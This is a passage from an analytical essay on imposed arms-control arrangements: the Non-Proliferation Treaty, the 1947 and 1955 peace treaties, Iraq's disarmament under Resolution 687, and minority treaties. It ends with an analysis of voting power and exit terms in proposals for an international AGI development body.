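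Nuti's objection is persuasive about motives, but it does not refute the evidence of joint action. It also shows a limit of go-it-alone power. The superpowers could have started the treaty without Mexico or Morocco and still gained from it. But a treaty without West Germany would have been worth little to the Soviet Union, so they could not leave Bonn out and wait for it to change its mind.

### Pressure on West Germany

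West Germany had promised in 1954 not to make atomic weapons on its own territory, which left room for joint projects abroad that the new treaty would rule out. Gerzhoy (2015), in *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint*, argues from West German policy between 1954 and 1969 that American protection alone was not enough to keep the country from building a bomb. The usual explanation is that protection made a bomb unnecessary, but a government can never be certain that its ally's commitment will last, so it has a reason to want both the ally and the bomb. To stop such a state, the ally must threaten to withdraw protection if the state goes nuclear and promise to continue protecting it if it does not. The threat works only on a state that depends heavily on the ally for its defence.

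Twelve of the 27 countries under American protection explored or pursued nuclear weapons during the Cold War, including some with American troops and nuclear weapons on their soil, according to Gerzhoy's figures in Miller (2016), *Article Review 50*. This is hard to explain if protection removes the desire for a bomb. Miller finds the West German case convincing but thinks Gerzhoy leaves open what it takes to reassure an ally. West German interest in nuclear weapons revived when President Lyndon Johnson dropped the Multilateral Force, an American proposal for a jointly controlled NATO nuclear fleet, even though American troops were still in West Germany.

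Miller also asks why allies started weapons programmes if they could expect such pressure. He answers that the United States had no credible reputation for enforcing non-proliferation until the 1970s, so West Germany may not have expected the pressure.

Many West German politicians regarded the Non-Proliferation Treaty as another penalty for losing the war. Franz Josef Strauss, the finance minister and leader of the Bavarian conservatives, compared it to a new Versailles. Adenauer, by then retired, compared it to the Morgenthau Plan, an American wartime proposal to strip Germany of its heavy industry. Willy Brandt, the foreign minister and leader of the Social Democrats, supported the treaty. According to *German Nuclear Independence from Washington?* (Payne 2026), West Germany decided to sign only with the election of September 1969, which led to Brandt becoming chancellor. His government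 signed that November. West Germany ratified the treaty in 1975, after the European Community's atomic agency agreed to share the inspections with the International Atomic Energy Agency.

American pressure therefore better explains why no West German government built a bomb than why West Germany signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty when it did. West Germany depended on American troops just as much before the election as after it. The election changed the governing coalition, and Brandt had his own reason to sign, because he wanted better relations with the Soviet Union and its allies.

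The case still counts as coercion, at least in part, because West Germany had built its defence around American troops by the 1960s, and refusing would have put that defence at risk. An American official could have objected that the troops were a favour the United States was free to end. Whether that objection holds again depends on the baseline.

South Korea had a similar experience in the 1970s. When it planned to buy a French plant that could separate plutonium, the United States threatened to stop supplying fuel and equipment for a reactor under construction, and promised to keep its forces in South Korea. South Korea gave up the purchase. Bell et al. (2023) attribute such successes to the United States' military and economic strength and its position in the civilian nuclear industry.

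### Members that wanted the treaty

Most members needed no such pressure. Verdier puts Mexico, Ecuador, Peru, Bolivia, Senegal and Morocco among the states that would probably have given up the nuclear option for much less than the treaty offered. They were at peace with their neighbours, had no great nuclear ambitions and wanted fuel for research reactors.

Sweden gave up more. Its prime minister, Tage Erlander, told the United States in 1963 that Sweden could build nuclear weapons rather quickly but did not want to. He said the decision would depend on whether West Germany acquired them, and he hoped an agreement between the great powers would spare his government the choice. For Sweden, the main benefit of the treaty was that it limited other countries.

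Verdier's model shows why a state might accept a limit that it would never adopt alone. Two rival neighbours each decide whether to build a bomb, at a cost *c*. A state that arms alone gains influence worth *z*, and its neighbour loses the same amount. The payoffs are:

- neither arms: 0 each;
- one arms: *z* − *c* for that state and −*z* for the other;
- both arm: −*c* each, because their influence cancels out.

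If *z* is greater than *c*, each state does better by arming whatever the other does. Both therefore arm and end up at −*c*, although both would prefer 0. The superpowers can change this by offering a benefit *a* for joining the treaty and threatening a penalty *d* for staying out. If the treaty also deters cheating, a state will join when

*a* + *d* ≥ *z* − *c*

Suppose that a bomb costs 2. Mild rivals with *z* at 3 need a combined benefit and penalty worth only 1, while bitter rivals with *z* at 10 need 8. Offering everyone what the bitter rivals require would be wasteful. Verdier argues that the superpowers instead wrote a modest treaty for the easy cases, added security guarantees or threats for the intermediate ones, and punished some of the rest. He tested the argument on membership data and found the statistical relationship he expected.

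In this model, two rivals that both join receive *a* instead of −*c*, so they are better off than they would have been without the treaty, even if it took a threat to make them join. This is the reverse of Gruber's example, in which the state that joins is worse off. Which case fits a country depends largely on what its neighbours would have done without the treaty. Verdier assumes the two rivals are equally able to arm. A country that could have built a bomb when its neighbour could not would have given up a real advantage by joining.

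Hunt's earlier dissertation, *Into the bargain*, also rejects the view that American and Soviet hegemony explains the treaty. That seems right for the treaty as a whole, since two governments could hardly have coerced more than a hundred others. It is compatible with Coe and Vaynman's claim that hegemony was decisive for a few governments.

### The extension of 1995

The United States and the Soviet Union wanted the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty to be permanent, but other governments limited its initial term to 25 years. A conference would then decide by majority whether to extend it indefinitely or for fixed periods. The non-nuclear states could therefore threaten to let it lapse if the five recognized nuclear states did not disarm.

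They lost this leverage in May 1995, when the conference extended the treaty indefinitely. Craig, Ruzicka and Egeland (2025), in *A subtle call to greatness*, attribute the outcome to American dominance after the Soviet collapse. During the Cold War, a state under American pressure could hint at moving closer to Moscow, and Washington often overlooked an ally's nuclear programme because it needed the ally. Neither protection remained by 1995. Craig and colleagues say the United States and several allies used arm-twisting and divide-and-rule tactics against a large majority that wanted to tie the extension to progress on disarmament. They argue that Washington could have accepted that condition and won easily if it had cared only about non-proliferation.

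The conference also gave the majority a list of disarmament goals, a stronger review process and a resolution on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, but the extension did not legally depend on any of them. Many governments probably would have preferred an extension with conditions but accepted a permanent treaty rather than risk its collapse, which fits Gruber's argument.

### States that stayed out or left

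India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. India and Pakistan have tested nuclear weapons openly, while Israel neither confirms nor denies that it has them. By Verdier's reasoning, these states' rivalries were too intense for any realistic mix of rewards and penalties to persuade them to join. Some other long-term holdouts joined once their circumstances changed. South Africa dismantled its six bombs and joined in 1991. Argentina joined in 1995 and Brazil in 1998, after they had ended their nuclear rivalry.

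Some states that stayed out of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty faced less pressure than the superpowers had intended, because the United States put other goals first. President Nixon and the Israeli prime minister, Golda Meir, reached an understanding that Israel would not test or declare its nuclear weapons. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, the United States set aside its objections to Pakistan's nuclear programme because it needed Pakistan's help. In 2008, at Washington's request, the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its requirement for full inspection.

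North Korea is the only member of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty to have announced its withdrawal. It joined in 1985, gave notice in 1993, suspended the notice a day before it took effect, and revived it in January 2003. It tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. Some governments dispute that the withdrawal was valid. Membership did not guarantee restraint, since Iraq had a secret nuclear weapons programme as a member until its defeat in 1991.

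### The treaty after the 2026 review conference

Members review the treaty about every five years and normally adopt a final document by consensus. The conference that ended in New York on 22 May 2026 was the third in a row to fail to adopt one. According to Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), a major obstacle was a sentence in the draft saying that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. The United States insisted on keeping it. Iran rejected it and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its internationally inspected nuclear sites. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, did not put the text forward. Russia, China and Iran then blocked even an agreement on improving the review process, according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further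 away* (2026).

Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, notes that the conferences of 2015, 2022 and 2026 each deadlocked over a single regional issue, and concludes that reviews should not focus on such issues. Chatham House thinks the 2026 talks might have failed even without the dispute over Iran, since states also disagreed over North Korea and Ukraine. BASIC, in *A Broken Bargain?*, argues that the deeper problem is that governments increasingly treat the treaty's obligations as separate, when each was meant to support the others. Six months later, Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, still found divisions over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses.

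A failed NPT review conference does not change anyone's legal duties. *Looking Beyond the NPT Review Conference* (Wan, 2026) counts 190 members of the treaty. Iran is a more immediate test. In mid-November, its parliament debated leaving the treaty, according to Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026). On 23 November, the legislator Azizi said that several withdrawal bills were ready and awaited a decision by Iran's leaders, according to RIA Novosti's *Иран подготовил несколько законопроектов о выходе из ДНЯО, заявил депутат* (2026).

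The cooperation that Coe and Vaynman describe has also weakened. A January 2026 Quincy Institute brief warns that the arms race among the United States, Russia and China encourages other states to seek their own weapons and makes it harder for the three to stop them.

### One treaty, several modes

Members differed so much in their ability to refuse, the first of the four tests, that no single mode fits the treaty.

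| States | What led them to join or stay out | Closest mode |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden, Mexico, Morocco | The treaty's own terms | Contract |
| West Germany | American threats and assurances, then a change of government | Coercion, mixed with bargaining |
| Soviet allies in eastern Europe | Soviet protection, with little freedom to refuse | Between contract and imposition |
| Ukraine, Belarus, Kazakhstan | Money and security assurances after 1991 | Contract, under pressure |
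| India, Israel, Pakistan | Rivalries that outweighed the rewards and penalties | None, since they never joined |

For the states in the first row, accepting inspectors was delegation. Verdier treats the Soviet allies as having exchanged nuclear weapons for protection. This overstates their freedom to choose, because Moscow decided much larger questions for most of them. Ukraine gave up the Soviet warheads on its territory and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1994 with assurances from the United States, Britain and Russia that they would respect its borders. Russia broke its assurance in 2014, which has made similar promises less credible.

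The second and third tests have the same answers for every state. The duties are unequal by design, and each of the five nuclear-weapon states can veto amendments. An amendment also needs the approval of a majority of members, including all those on the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency. It binds only the states that ratify it, so the five cannot change the terms for the others as the Ruhr Authority's founders could.

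The treaty looks freer on the fourth test than most of the earlier arrangements, since any member can leave. How much this right matters depends on how the strongest states would respond. When North Korea left, American forces were across its border, but it had enough artillery near Seoul to do great damage there if attacked. Iran's nuclear sites came under attack while it was still a member.

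## Whether imposed controls work and last

An imposed control can achieve its aim yet end within a few years, or it can last for decades without anyone testing it. It therefore helps to ask separately whether the controls achieved their aim, how long they lasted and how much resentment they caused.

| Case | Did the controls achieve their aim? | How long did they last? | Resentment |
|---|---|---|---|
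| Germany after 1919 | For about a decade | Inspectors left in 1927, open breach in 1935 | High |
| Italy, 1947 treaty | Events overtook the aim | About four years | High at first |
| Finland, 1947 treaty | Mostly | 43 years | Low in public |
| Austria, 1955 treaty | Mostly | 35 years | Low, apart from a ban on missiles |
| West Germany after 1954 | Yes, with little testing | 30 years for conventional weapons | Low |
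| Japan | No treaty limits | Its own constitution took their place | Low over arms, higher over American bases |
| Iraq after 1991 | Yes, but the inspectors could not prove it | Inspections in 1991–98 and 2002–03 | High |

The last column is the least reliable, because it rests on how politicians and officials behaved and not on any consistent measure of opinion.

### The treaties of 1947 and 1955

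In February 1947 the Allies signed peace treaties with Italy, Finland, Hungary, Romania and Bulgaria. Each treaty limited the country's armed forces and banned certain weapons.

The limits on Italy's armed forces were out of date before anyone signed them. Italy had changed sides in 1943, and by the end of 1945 the Allies, mainly the British, were supplying its army and air force, as Ilaria Poggiolini and Leopoldo Nuti show in Tanner's volume. France still obtained a ceiling of 200 medium and heavy tanks and a demilitarised strip 20 kilometres deep along its border. The Soviet Union then insisted on the same strip along the Yugoslav border. American officials saw almost at once that they had put strict limits on a country they wanted as an ally. When Japan received a treaty without arms limits in 1951, Italy asked for equal treatment, and the western signatories released it from the limits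 that December. The Soviet Union refused to do the same but could not prevent the release.

Finland could have no more than 34,400 soldiers and 60 combat aircraft, and no guided missiles. In the 1960s it persuaded the other parties that the missile ban did not cover defensive weapons. In September 1990 it announced that the military clauses, except the ban on nuclear weapons, had lost their meaning, and nobody objected.

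Austria's 1955 treaty ended ten years of occupation. It set no ceiling on troops but banned guided missiles, which became a serious handicap once modern armies relied on them against tanks and aircraft. Austrian officials began looking for a way out in 1964. Heinz Vetschera, who wrote the Austrian chapter in Tanner's volume, calls 1970 to 1976 "the years of ordered silence" on the subject. Austria declared most of the limits obsolete in November 1990, a few weeks after Finland.

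The treaties with Hungary, Romania and Bulgaria failed because the Soviet Union, which was in the best position to enforce them, did not want to. It had these countries exceed the treaty limits while it prepared for a possible war with Yugoslavia.

The controls on Finland and Austria lasted 35 years or more, although Tanner, whose volume covers both, writes that the coercive character of such controls prevents them from becoming lasting agreements. The two countries were small and neutral and had little wish for large armies, so the limits burdened them less than they would have burdened Germany in the 1920s. Duration is also a poor measure of success. Italy's limits ended quickly because the western powers changed their minds, while Finland's probably lasted so long partly because raising the subject with Moscow was risky.

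### Iraq and Resolution 687

Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and a coalition led by the United States drove its army out in February 1991 but stopped well short of Baghdad. As in Germany in 1918, the defeated state kept its government and many of its weapons, and the victors used arms control to reduce the military power it still had.

The UN Security Council's *Resolution 687* (1991), of 3 April, set the terms of the ceasefire:

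- Iraq had to give up all chemical and biological weapons, and all ballistic missiles with a range of more than 150 kilometres.
- It could not acquire nuclear weapons, and the International Atomic Energy Agency would take away any material it could use to make them.
- It had 15 days to declare what it had and where.
- It had to accept monitoring afterwards, with no end date.

The sanctions the UN Security Council had imposed in 1990 would stay until Iraq complied, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iraq*, a chronology of the inspections. Iraq accepted the terms within three days, in a letter protesting that it had no other choice. The Council described Iraq's disarmament as a step towards a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, much as the victors of 1919 had called Germany's disarmament a first step towards disarmament by all countries, but each time only the defeated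 state was required to disarm.

A new body, the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM), dealt with everything except nuclear weapons. Its inspectors had greater powers than the Allied officers had in Germany. They could enter any site without notice, copy documents, take samples and interview staff. They flew their own helicopters, and the United States lent them a U-2 spy plane. They could also take possession of chemical and biological weapons and destroy them, instead of waiting for the Iraqi government to do it.

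Iraq challenged these powers from the start. In June 1991 soldiers fired over the heads of inspectors photographing trucks loaded with equipment for enriching uranium. In September officials kept a team in a Baghdad car park for four days because it would not hand back documents about the nuclear programme. The Security Council responded with further resolutions, and the United States and its allies sometimes threatened or used force.

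### What the inspectors destroyed

UNSCOM reports that it supervised the destruction of 48 operational long-range missiles, 38,537 chemical munitions (some of them empty), 690 tonnes of chemical agent and more than 3,000 tonnes of the chemicals used to make it. The Project on Defense Alternatives, an American research group, puts the agent at 760 tons, which is the same amount if it means American short tons. The group also says the inspectors had done most of this work by 1996.

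The 48 missiles matched the number Iraq had declared. It had kept another 85, as a table by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2008) shows, and had declared no biological weapons at all. In March 1992 Iraq admitted that it had held weapons back, but said it had secretly destroyed them the previous summer. This was also a breach, because the Council had required supervised destruction. It left inspectors with fragments that they could dig up and count but never fully match to weapons, and Iraq said it had few records.

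Inspectors in Iraq, like those in Germany in the 1920s, had the right to go anywhere but still needed someone to tell them where to look. Iraq denied having had an offensive biological programme until July 1995, when it admitted producing biological agents but still denied putting them into weapons. The following month Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. Iraq then admitted that it had made biological weapons. It led inspectors to a farm where it had stored hundreds of thousands of pages of documents, and blamed Kamel for hiding them. In 1996 the inspectors demolished Al-Hakam, the main biological weapons plant, which Iraq had claimed was an animal feed factory.

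### The breakdown of 1998

By 1997 the members of the Security Council disagreed about what Iraq still had to do. Russia, France and China wanted to move towards lifting the sanctions. The American secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, said in March that her government did not agree that sanctions should end once Iraq met its obligations on weapons. In October 1998 Congress made the removal of Saddam's government official American policy. Iraq therefore had less and less reason to expect anything in return for cooperating.

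Iraq stopped cooperating with inspections in August 1998 and with monitoring in October. It gave way in November under threat of bombing, but in mid-December UNSCOM's chairman, Richard Butler, reported that Iraq was obstructing the work again. The inspectors left, and the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for four days. The Washington Institute's *Disarming Iraq* (1999) judged that the bombing had ended UNSCOM, which had by then dismantled most of Iraq's capabilities. Press reports in January 1999 that American intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on Saddam's security services made UNSCOM's return even less likely.

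UNSCOM had given a mixed assessment of its own work while it was still inspecting. The British Iraq Inquiry's *UK Iraq strategy 1990 to 2000* quotes UNSCOM's claim that international inspections with expert staff and modern technology "can achieve effective results". But UNSCOM could not state that Iraq had accounted for everything, and its early 1999 report to the Council, *Disarmament*, has an annex on Iraqi obstruction. The Project on Defense Alternatives lists the main gaps, which included about 20 missiles, 50 missile warheads, 650 filled munitions and 1.6 tons of the nerve agent VX. The inspectors lacked proof that Iraq had destroyed these items, which is not the same as having evidence that it still had them.

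### What the invaders found

Inspectors from a successor body, UNMOVIC, returned in November 2002 under the threat of an American invasion. They oversaw the destruction of about 65 Al-Samoud missiles, which had flown further than 150 kilometres in tests, and found some empty chemical munitions. They left in March 2003, days before the invasion.

The American-led Iraq Survey Group then searched Iraq for more than a year. Its 2004 report concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile and ended its nuclear weapons programme in 1991, and had given up its biological plans after the loss of Al-Hakam. The report also concluded that Saddam had wanted to keep the ability to start again once sanctions ended. American troops later found several thousand chemical munitions, but these dated from before 1991. In *The Poisoned Chalice of Foreign Imposed Regime Change* (E-International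 Relations), the political scientist Dan Reiter credits sanctions and inspections together with essentially eliminating the weapons.

In the first few months of inspections, Iraq destroyed many of the weapons it had hidden before inspectors found them. Fear of discovery probably did as much to disarm the country as the inspections did.

The controls thus disarmed Iraq but did not convince the governments that had imposed them that it had disarmed. Iraq was partly to blame, since it had lied for years and destroyed the evidence along with the weapons. Saddam also seems to have wanted Iran to remain unsure whether Iraq still had them. But a government has little reason to prove it has disarmed if it expects its enemies to seek its removal anyway. The sanctions also impoverished ordinary Iraqis, and much of the country's resentment was directed at the sanctions rather than the inspectors.

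### Gaza under Resolution 2803

The Security Council authorised another imposed disarmament in Resolution 2803 of November 2025. The resolution welcomed a Board of Peace, chaired by President Trump, as a temporary administration for Gaza. It also authorised an international force whose tasks include destroying military infrastructure and permanently removing the weapons of armed groups. Russia and China abstained. The Palestinian Authority welcomed the resolution, but Hamas, which would have to disarm, rejected it.

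The comparison with Iraq is loose because Gaza is not a recognised state and the Council is trying to disarm a movement instead of an army. The Gaza mandate expires on 31 December 2027 unless the Council renews it, whereas Iraq's obligations had no end date and the United States could block any decision to lift the sanctions. An end date lets the controlled side expect the controls to end, but it also lets an armed group work out how long it would have to wait.

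### Promises to protect minorities

Too few arms controls have followed major wars for statistical analysis. Treaties protecting religious and ethnic minorities offer a longer record. In *The Westphalian Model and Minority-Rights Guarantees in Europe*, Krasner and Froats (1996) compare these treaties from the sixteenth century to the 1990s. They conclude that guarantees usually failed when strong states imposed or coerced them, but did better when governments had bargained for them or wanted them.

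On their account, a new state promises whatever the great powers ask because it needs recognition. Once the powers have recognised it, they can hardly withdraw recognition, because they need a government to deal with. They have then lost their main source of pressure, and whether the state keeps its promise depends on whether anyone inside the country supports it.

The powers recognised Romania in 1880 after it declared that Jews could become citizens. But Romania then required a separate act of parliament for each applicant, and only 200 of some 269,000 Jews obtained citizenship. In the 1890s it excluded those without citizenship from professional schools and later from secondary and higher education.

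After the First World War the victors added enforcement. Minorities could petition the League of Nations, which received 473 petitions between 1921 and 1938, including 203 about Poland and 78 about Romania. When Poland evicted German settlers, it ignored the League's Council and then a ruling by the international court, though it eventually paid 2.7 million zlotys in compensation. In September 1934 Poland renounced its obligations altogether.

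Bargained guarantees tended to be self-enforcing because each side could retaliate if the other broke them. After the Peace of Westphalia, a Catholic ruler who expelled Protestants could expect Protestant rulers to retaliate against their own Catholic subjects, as they did after the archbishop of Salzburg expelled Protestants in 1731.

The pattern is convincing, but it has exceptions. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania made their promises as a condition of joining the League, and Krasner and Froats count them among the countries that kept most of their minority populations and integrated them. A 1946 agreement between Italy and Austria on German speakers in South Tyrol achieved little until extremists began setting off bombs and Austria renewed its pressure. The petition figures are also hard to interpret, because a country with large, well-organised minorities would produce more complaints at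 any level of mistreatment.

The argument about timing helps explain why Iraq disarmed but Poland broke its promises. The League had nothing to withhold from Poland after 1919. The Security Council controlled Iraq's oil exports for years, so it still had leverage after Iraq signed.

### Imposed governments

Victors sometimes replace the loser's government instead of supervising it. This is a much blunter form of control than inspection, but it happens often enough to count.

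Lo, Hashimoto and Reiter (2008), in *Ensuring Peace*, studied every period of peace that followed a ceasefire between states from 1914 to 2001. They used duration analysis, which estimates how the risk of a new war changes with time and circumstances among pairs of countries still at peace. Peace lasted longer when the victor had imposed a new government. The effect faded with time if that government was a puppet, but not if it was a democracy. The strength of the ceasefire agreement made almost no difference, although Virginia Page Fortna, whose data the study extended, had argued in *Scraps of Paper?* (2003) that well-designed agreements help former enemies keep the peace.

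Downes and O'Rourke (2016), in *You Can't Always Get What You Want*, find that most imposed changes of government either failed to reduce the likelihood of armed disputes between the intervening country and its target or increased it. They argue that this happens because the new leader owes power to foreigners but has to survive at home, where carrying out the foreigners' wishes makes enemies. In 1997 Rwanda helped Laurent-Désiré Kabila to overthrow Mobutu Sese Seko in Zaire, and the next year Rwanda and Kabila's government were at war.

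The two findings conflict less than they seem to. Lo and colleagues examined only whether wars between states were followed by another war. Downes and O'Rourke also included covert operations in peacetime and counted confrontations short of war. A victor that occupies the whole country, as the Allies did in Germany and Japan, can prevent another war, while a government installed by a coup can soon turn on its sponsor.

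Imposed controls may keep the peace between states but make civil war more likely. A study of civil wars since 1920 by Reiter and Goran Peic, which Reiter describes in an article for E-International Relations, found that a civil war was eight times more likely after a foreign victor had replaced the government. The victor often breaks the state in the process. In Iraq, the occupiers dismissed the army and barred members of the ruling party from public jobs, which left fewer people to keep order or run the power stations. *Catastrophic Success* (Downes 2023), which covers two centuries of cases, also finds more civil wars and more violent removals of leaders after such replacements.

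Foreign-imposed regime change brought little democratic gain on average in the twentieth century, according to Downes and Monten's *Why Foreign-Imposed Regime Change Is Rarely a Path to Democracy*. Interventions by democracies did no better than those by dictatorships. Democracy was more likely when the intervener built institutions, for example by organising elections, in a country that was already fairly rich, had few ethnic divisions or had been a democracy before. Germany and Japan, whose occupations encouraged the hope that outsiders could impose democracy, met more of these conditions than Iraq or Afghanistan did. The weak, poor states that are easiest to overthrow are also the least likely to become democracies.

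### The selection problem

Most of these comparisons can mislead because victors are most likely to impose terms on states that would refuse a bargain. Suppose ten defeated states are willing to accept limits and ten are not. Nine of the willing states and three of the unwilling ones would keep their promises under any arrangement. If the victors bargain with the willing states and impose terms on the others, bargains will appear to succeed 90 percent of the time and impositions 30 percent, even though the method made no difference.

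Something similar happened with the minority treaties. Poland, Romania and Yugoslavia had large minorities at home and few of their own people abroad, so they had much to lose from the treaties and little to gain. Hungary was in the opposite position. The first three states had the same reasons to break the treaties later as they had to resist them in 1919.

The bias can also make imposed governments look better at keeping peace than they are. A victor can usually impose a government only after winning completely, and a country whose army no longer exists will not start another war soon, whoever governs it. Some of the peace that Lo and colleagues attribute to new governments may be due to the scale of the defeat. They tried to account for this by including changes in the balance of power in their analysis. Fortna faced the same objection about ceasefires, since former enemies may sign strong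 agreements only when they are already unlikely to fight again.

Foreign powers may choose to intervene in countries where democracy is already likely to succeed. To account for this, *Forced to Be Free?* (Downes and Monten 2013) matched countries where foreigners had replaced the government with similar countries where they had not. Its data contain 107 imposed changes of government since 1816. Peceny (2014) reports in *Article Review 26* that interventions that tried to build democratic institutions had a strong positive relationship with democracy across all 6,618 observations. Among the matched cases the relationship was much less certain, and a result that strong could appear by chance up to one time in ten. Part of the apparent success probably came from the choice of countries.

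Peceny accepts the method but thinks the choice of cases may have affected the result. Downes and Monten included only interventions that removed a leader by force or threat. This leaves out Bosnia, where foreign powers negotiated a settlement to a civil war, and El Salvador, where the United States pushed an allied government towards elections. It also leaves out failed attempts to overthrow a government, such as the American-backed rebellion in Angola, which would have counted against intervention. Matching is also limited because researchers can match countries by income or ethnic diversity but have no measure of how willing a government was to accept foreign control.

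Comparisons that hold one thing constant help show why states comply. Poland's minority treaty served as the model for the others, often word for word, so Poland and Czechoslovakia had nearly the same obligations under the same League. Their compliance differed because Czechoslovakia had wanted its treaty. It carried out most of the terms, though it never fully delivered the autonomy it had promised to Slovaks and Ruthenians. Pressure can matter too. Germany had the same treaty and the same army commander between 1921 and 1923, but its cooperation depended on whether the Allies were united. Iraq's ruler drove inspectors out in 1998 and readmitted them in 2002, once an invasion looked likely.

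## Who would be bound under proposals for an international AI monopoly

Nobody has yet founded an international AI monopoly, an arrangement in which only one internationally governed body may develop frontier AI. Several writers have proposed one, or something close to it, and some have drafted articles and voting rules. The four tests of refusal, duties, votes and exit apply to these drafts as well as to past treaties. They matter most for laggards, which here means states whose AI developers are behind the leaders, without implying defeat or fault.

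*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) was an early proposal of this kind. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can. One secure facility would be the only place in the world where anyone could lawfully train advanced AI. Member states would order cloud-computing companies to stop all other training runs above a suggested limit of 10²⁴ arithmetic operations (FLOP).

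Under the proposal by Hausenloy and colleagues, as in the Baruch Plan, one authority would have the sole right to do the dangerous AI work. The ban on doing it elsewhere would apply equally to all members. A state could stay out, but members would then stop selling it AI chips, chip designs and chipmaking equipment. Baruch specified who could punish whom, but Hausenloy and colleagues set no voting rules or exit terms and left political feasibility aside.

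In return for joining, states would get an equitable share of the benefits, probably starting with scientific results such as new medicines. The proposal favours having many states join the ban but only a few take part in the most sensitive research. The ban might begin as national bans in the United States and a few other countries that oversee most advanced AI development. Most countries that are behind in AI would then have to respond to rules that others had already made.

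### Nine founders and 52 percent

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which its author calls work in progress, proposes a body modelled on Intelsat, an organisation that the United States and ten other countries founded in 1964 to run communications satellites. The new body would hire one or more AI companies and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen. Eventually it would build superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. Members could not train models above 10²⁷ FLOP without its approval.

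Under Forethought's proposal, the founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to making chips. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, but the proposal leaves it out of the founding group to make China more likely to join. China could join only later, because the United States presumably wouldn't accept it as a founder.

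The organisation would divide its equity as follows:

- 52 percent for the United States;
- 15 percent for the other eight founders together;
- 10 percent for all countries "in good standing", half of it in equal shares and half by population;
- 23 percent for sale in stages to other countries, companies and individuals.

Votes depend on equity, but only countries can vote. The United States would therefore have 52 percent of the votes only if countries held and voted all the equity. If companies bought the whole 23 percent, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 points, or about 68 percent of the votes.

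| States voting together | Share of votes if countries hold all the equity | Share of votes if companies hold 23 percent |
|---|---|---|
| The United States | 52.0% | 67.5% |
| All nine founders | 67.0% | 87.0% |
| Everyone except the United States | 48.0% | 32.5% |
| Everyone except the founders | 33.0% | 13.0% |

Most decisions need a simple majority, so the United States could pass them alone, and no decision could pass without its support. Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes. These decisions include the choice of AI company, limits on the goals the AI is trained to follow, model releases, judgements about who is in good standing, and amendments to the treaty.

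If countries held all the equity, the nine founders would exceed two-thirds of the vote by a third of a percentage point, so all the other countries combined could not block them. If companies held at least 22% of the equity, the United States alone would have two-thirds of the vote. Unsold shares would have the same effect if they carried no votes, so the United States might start with two-thirds.

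It is also unclear whether countries in good standing could vote with the 10 percent they received. Forethought lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership, which suggests that non-members could not vote. In that case, the United States would reach two-thirds as soon as 12 of the 23 points were unsold or held by companies.

Major decisions would also need the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine, so any four could block one. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany could do so together, as could Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. This rule would be a serious check on American power, but it appears only in the main proposal. The draft treaty in the appendix requires two-thirds of the votes and does not mention the founders, probably by oversight. Under that text, the United States could sometimes amend the treaty alone, which no single founder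 of the Ruhr Authority could do.

Forethought also proposes physical checks in case the United States tried to take over the project after building AGI. Half of the computing power would be in other founding countries. The leaders of every founding member could shut down the data centres. If technically possible, each founder would hold part of the encrypted model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and two-thirds of the founders would have to agree to unlock them. These measures might restrain the United States more than the voting rules would, but the draft treaty includes only the one about where the computing power is located.

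### Good standing

A country outside the organisation would be in good standing if it had verifiably trained no model above the limit without permission and had not attacked members, online or otherwise. It would receive a share of the profits, limited access to the organisation's models, the right to trade in AI products and a fair share of newly valuable resources. Members would also promise not to use AI to violate its sovereignty. A country that lost its good standing would lose all of this, including any AI-related trade.

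The free equity would bring little influence even if it carried votes. If every country were in good standing, the equal half would give each about 0.03 of a percentage point. India, with nearly 18 percent of the world's population, would have about 0.9 points in all, while a board seat requires more than one percent of the investment. Countries would also have to join to buy frontier chips, so one that obeyed every rule but stayed out would lose access to them.

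The promise about sovereignty is a strange reward, because the United Nations Charter already prohibits force against other states. Withholding the promise from some countries implies that members might use AI against them. Forethought does not state this threat explicitly, but a government deciding whether to comply would notice it.

Whether a country that is behind in AI gains from the arrangement depends on the alternative. Compared with today, it gives up the right to train frontier models and, unless it becomes a member, the chips to run them at scale. It does gain money and perhaps some influence if the alternative is an American project that shares nothing. Forethought uses this second comparison, which is reasonable if the United States would otherwise go ahead alone. In that case, however, the arrangement fits Gruber's account of go-it-alone power.

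The other founders would be in a better position to bargain. They could threaten to withhold chipmaking machines from the United States or supply China instead, stop their citizens from working on American projects, or close their markets to American AI. Forethought also mentions threats of cyberattacks and strikes on data centres. It argues that such threats might not need to be very credible, because the United States would keep control of most of what happens. Keeping that control makes American agreement more plausible, but it also means the other founders would get less.

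The draft treaty has no withdrawal clause. It is labeled interim, with permanent terms due within five years of AGI's development or by 2045, whichever comes first. Intelsat also began with interim terms, and the American share of the votes, initially about 61 percent, fell under the permanent ones. That precedent is only partly reassuring, because if AGI arrived before the permanent terms were settled, the other members would renegotiate when the United States might no longer need their money or engineers.

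### A halt governed by two countries

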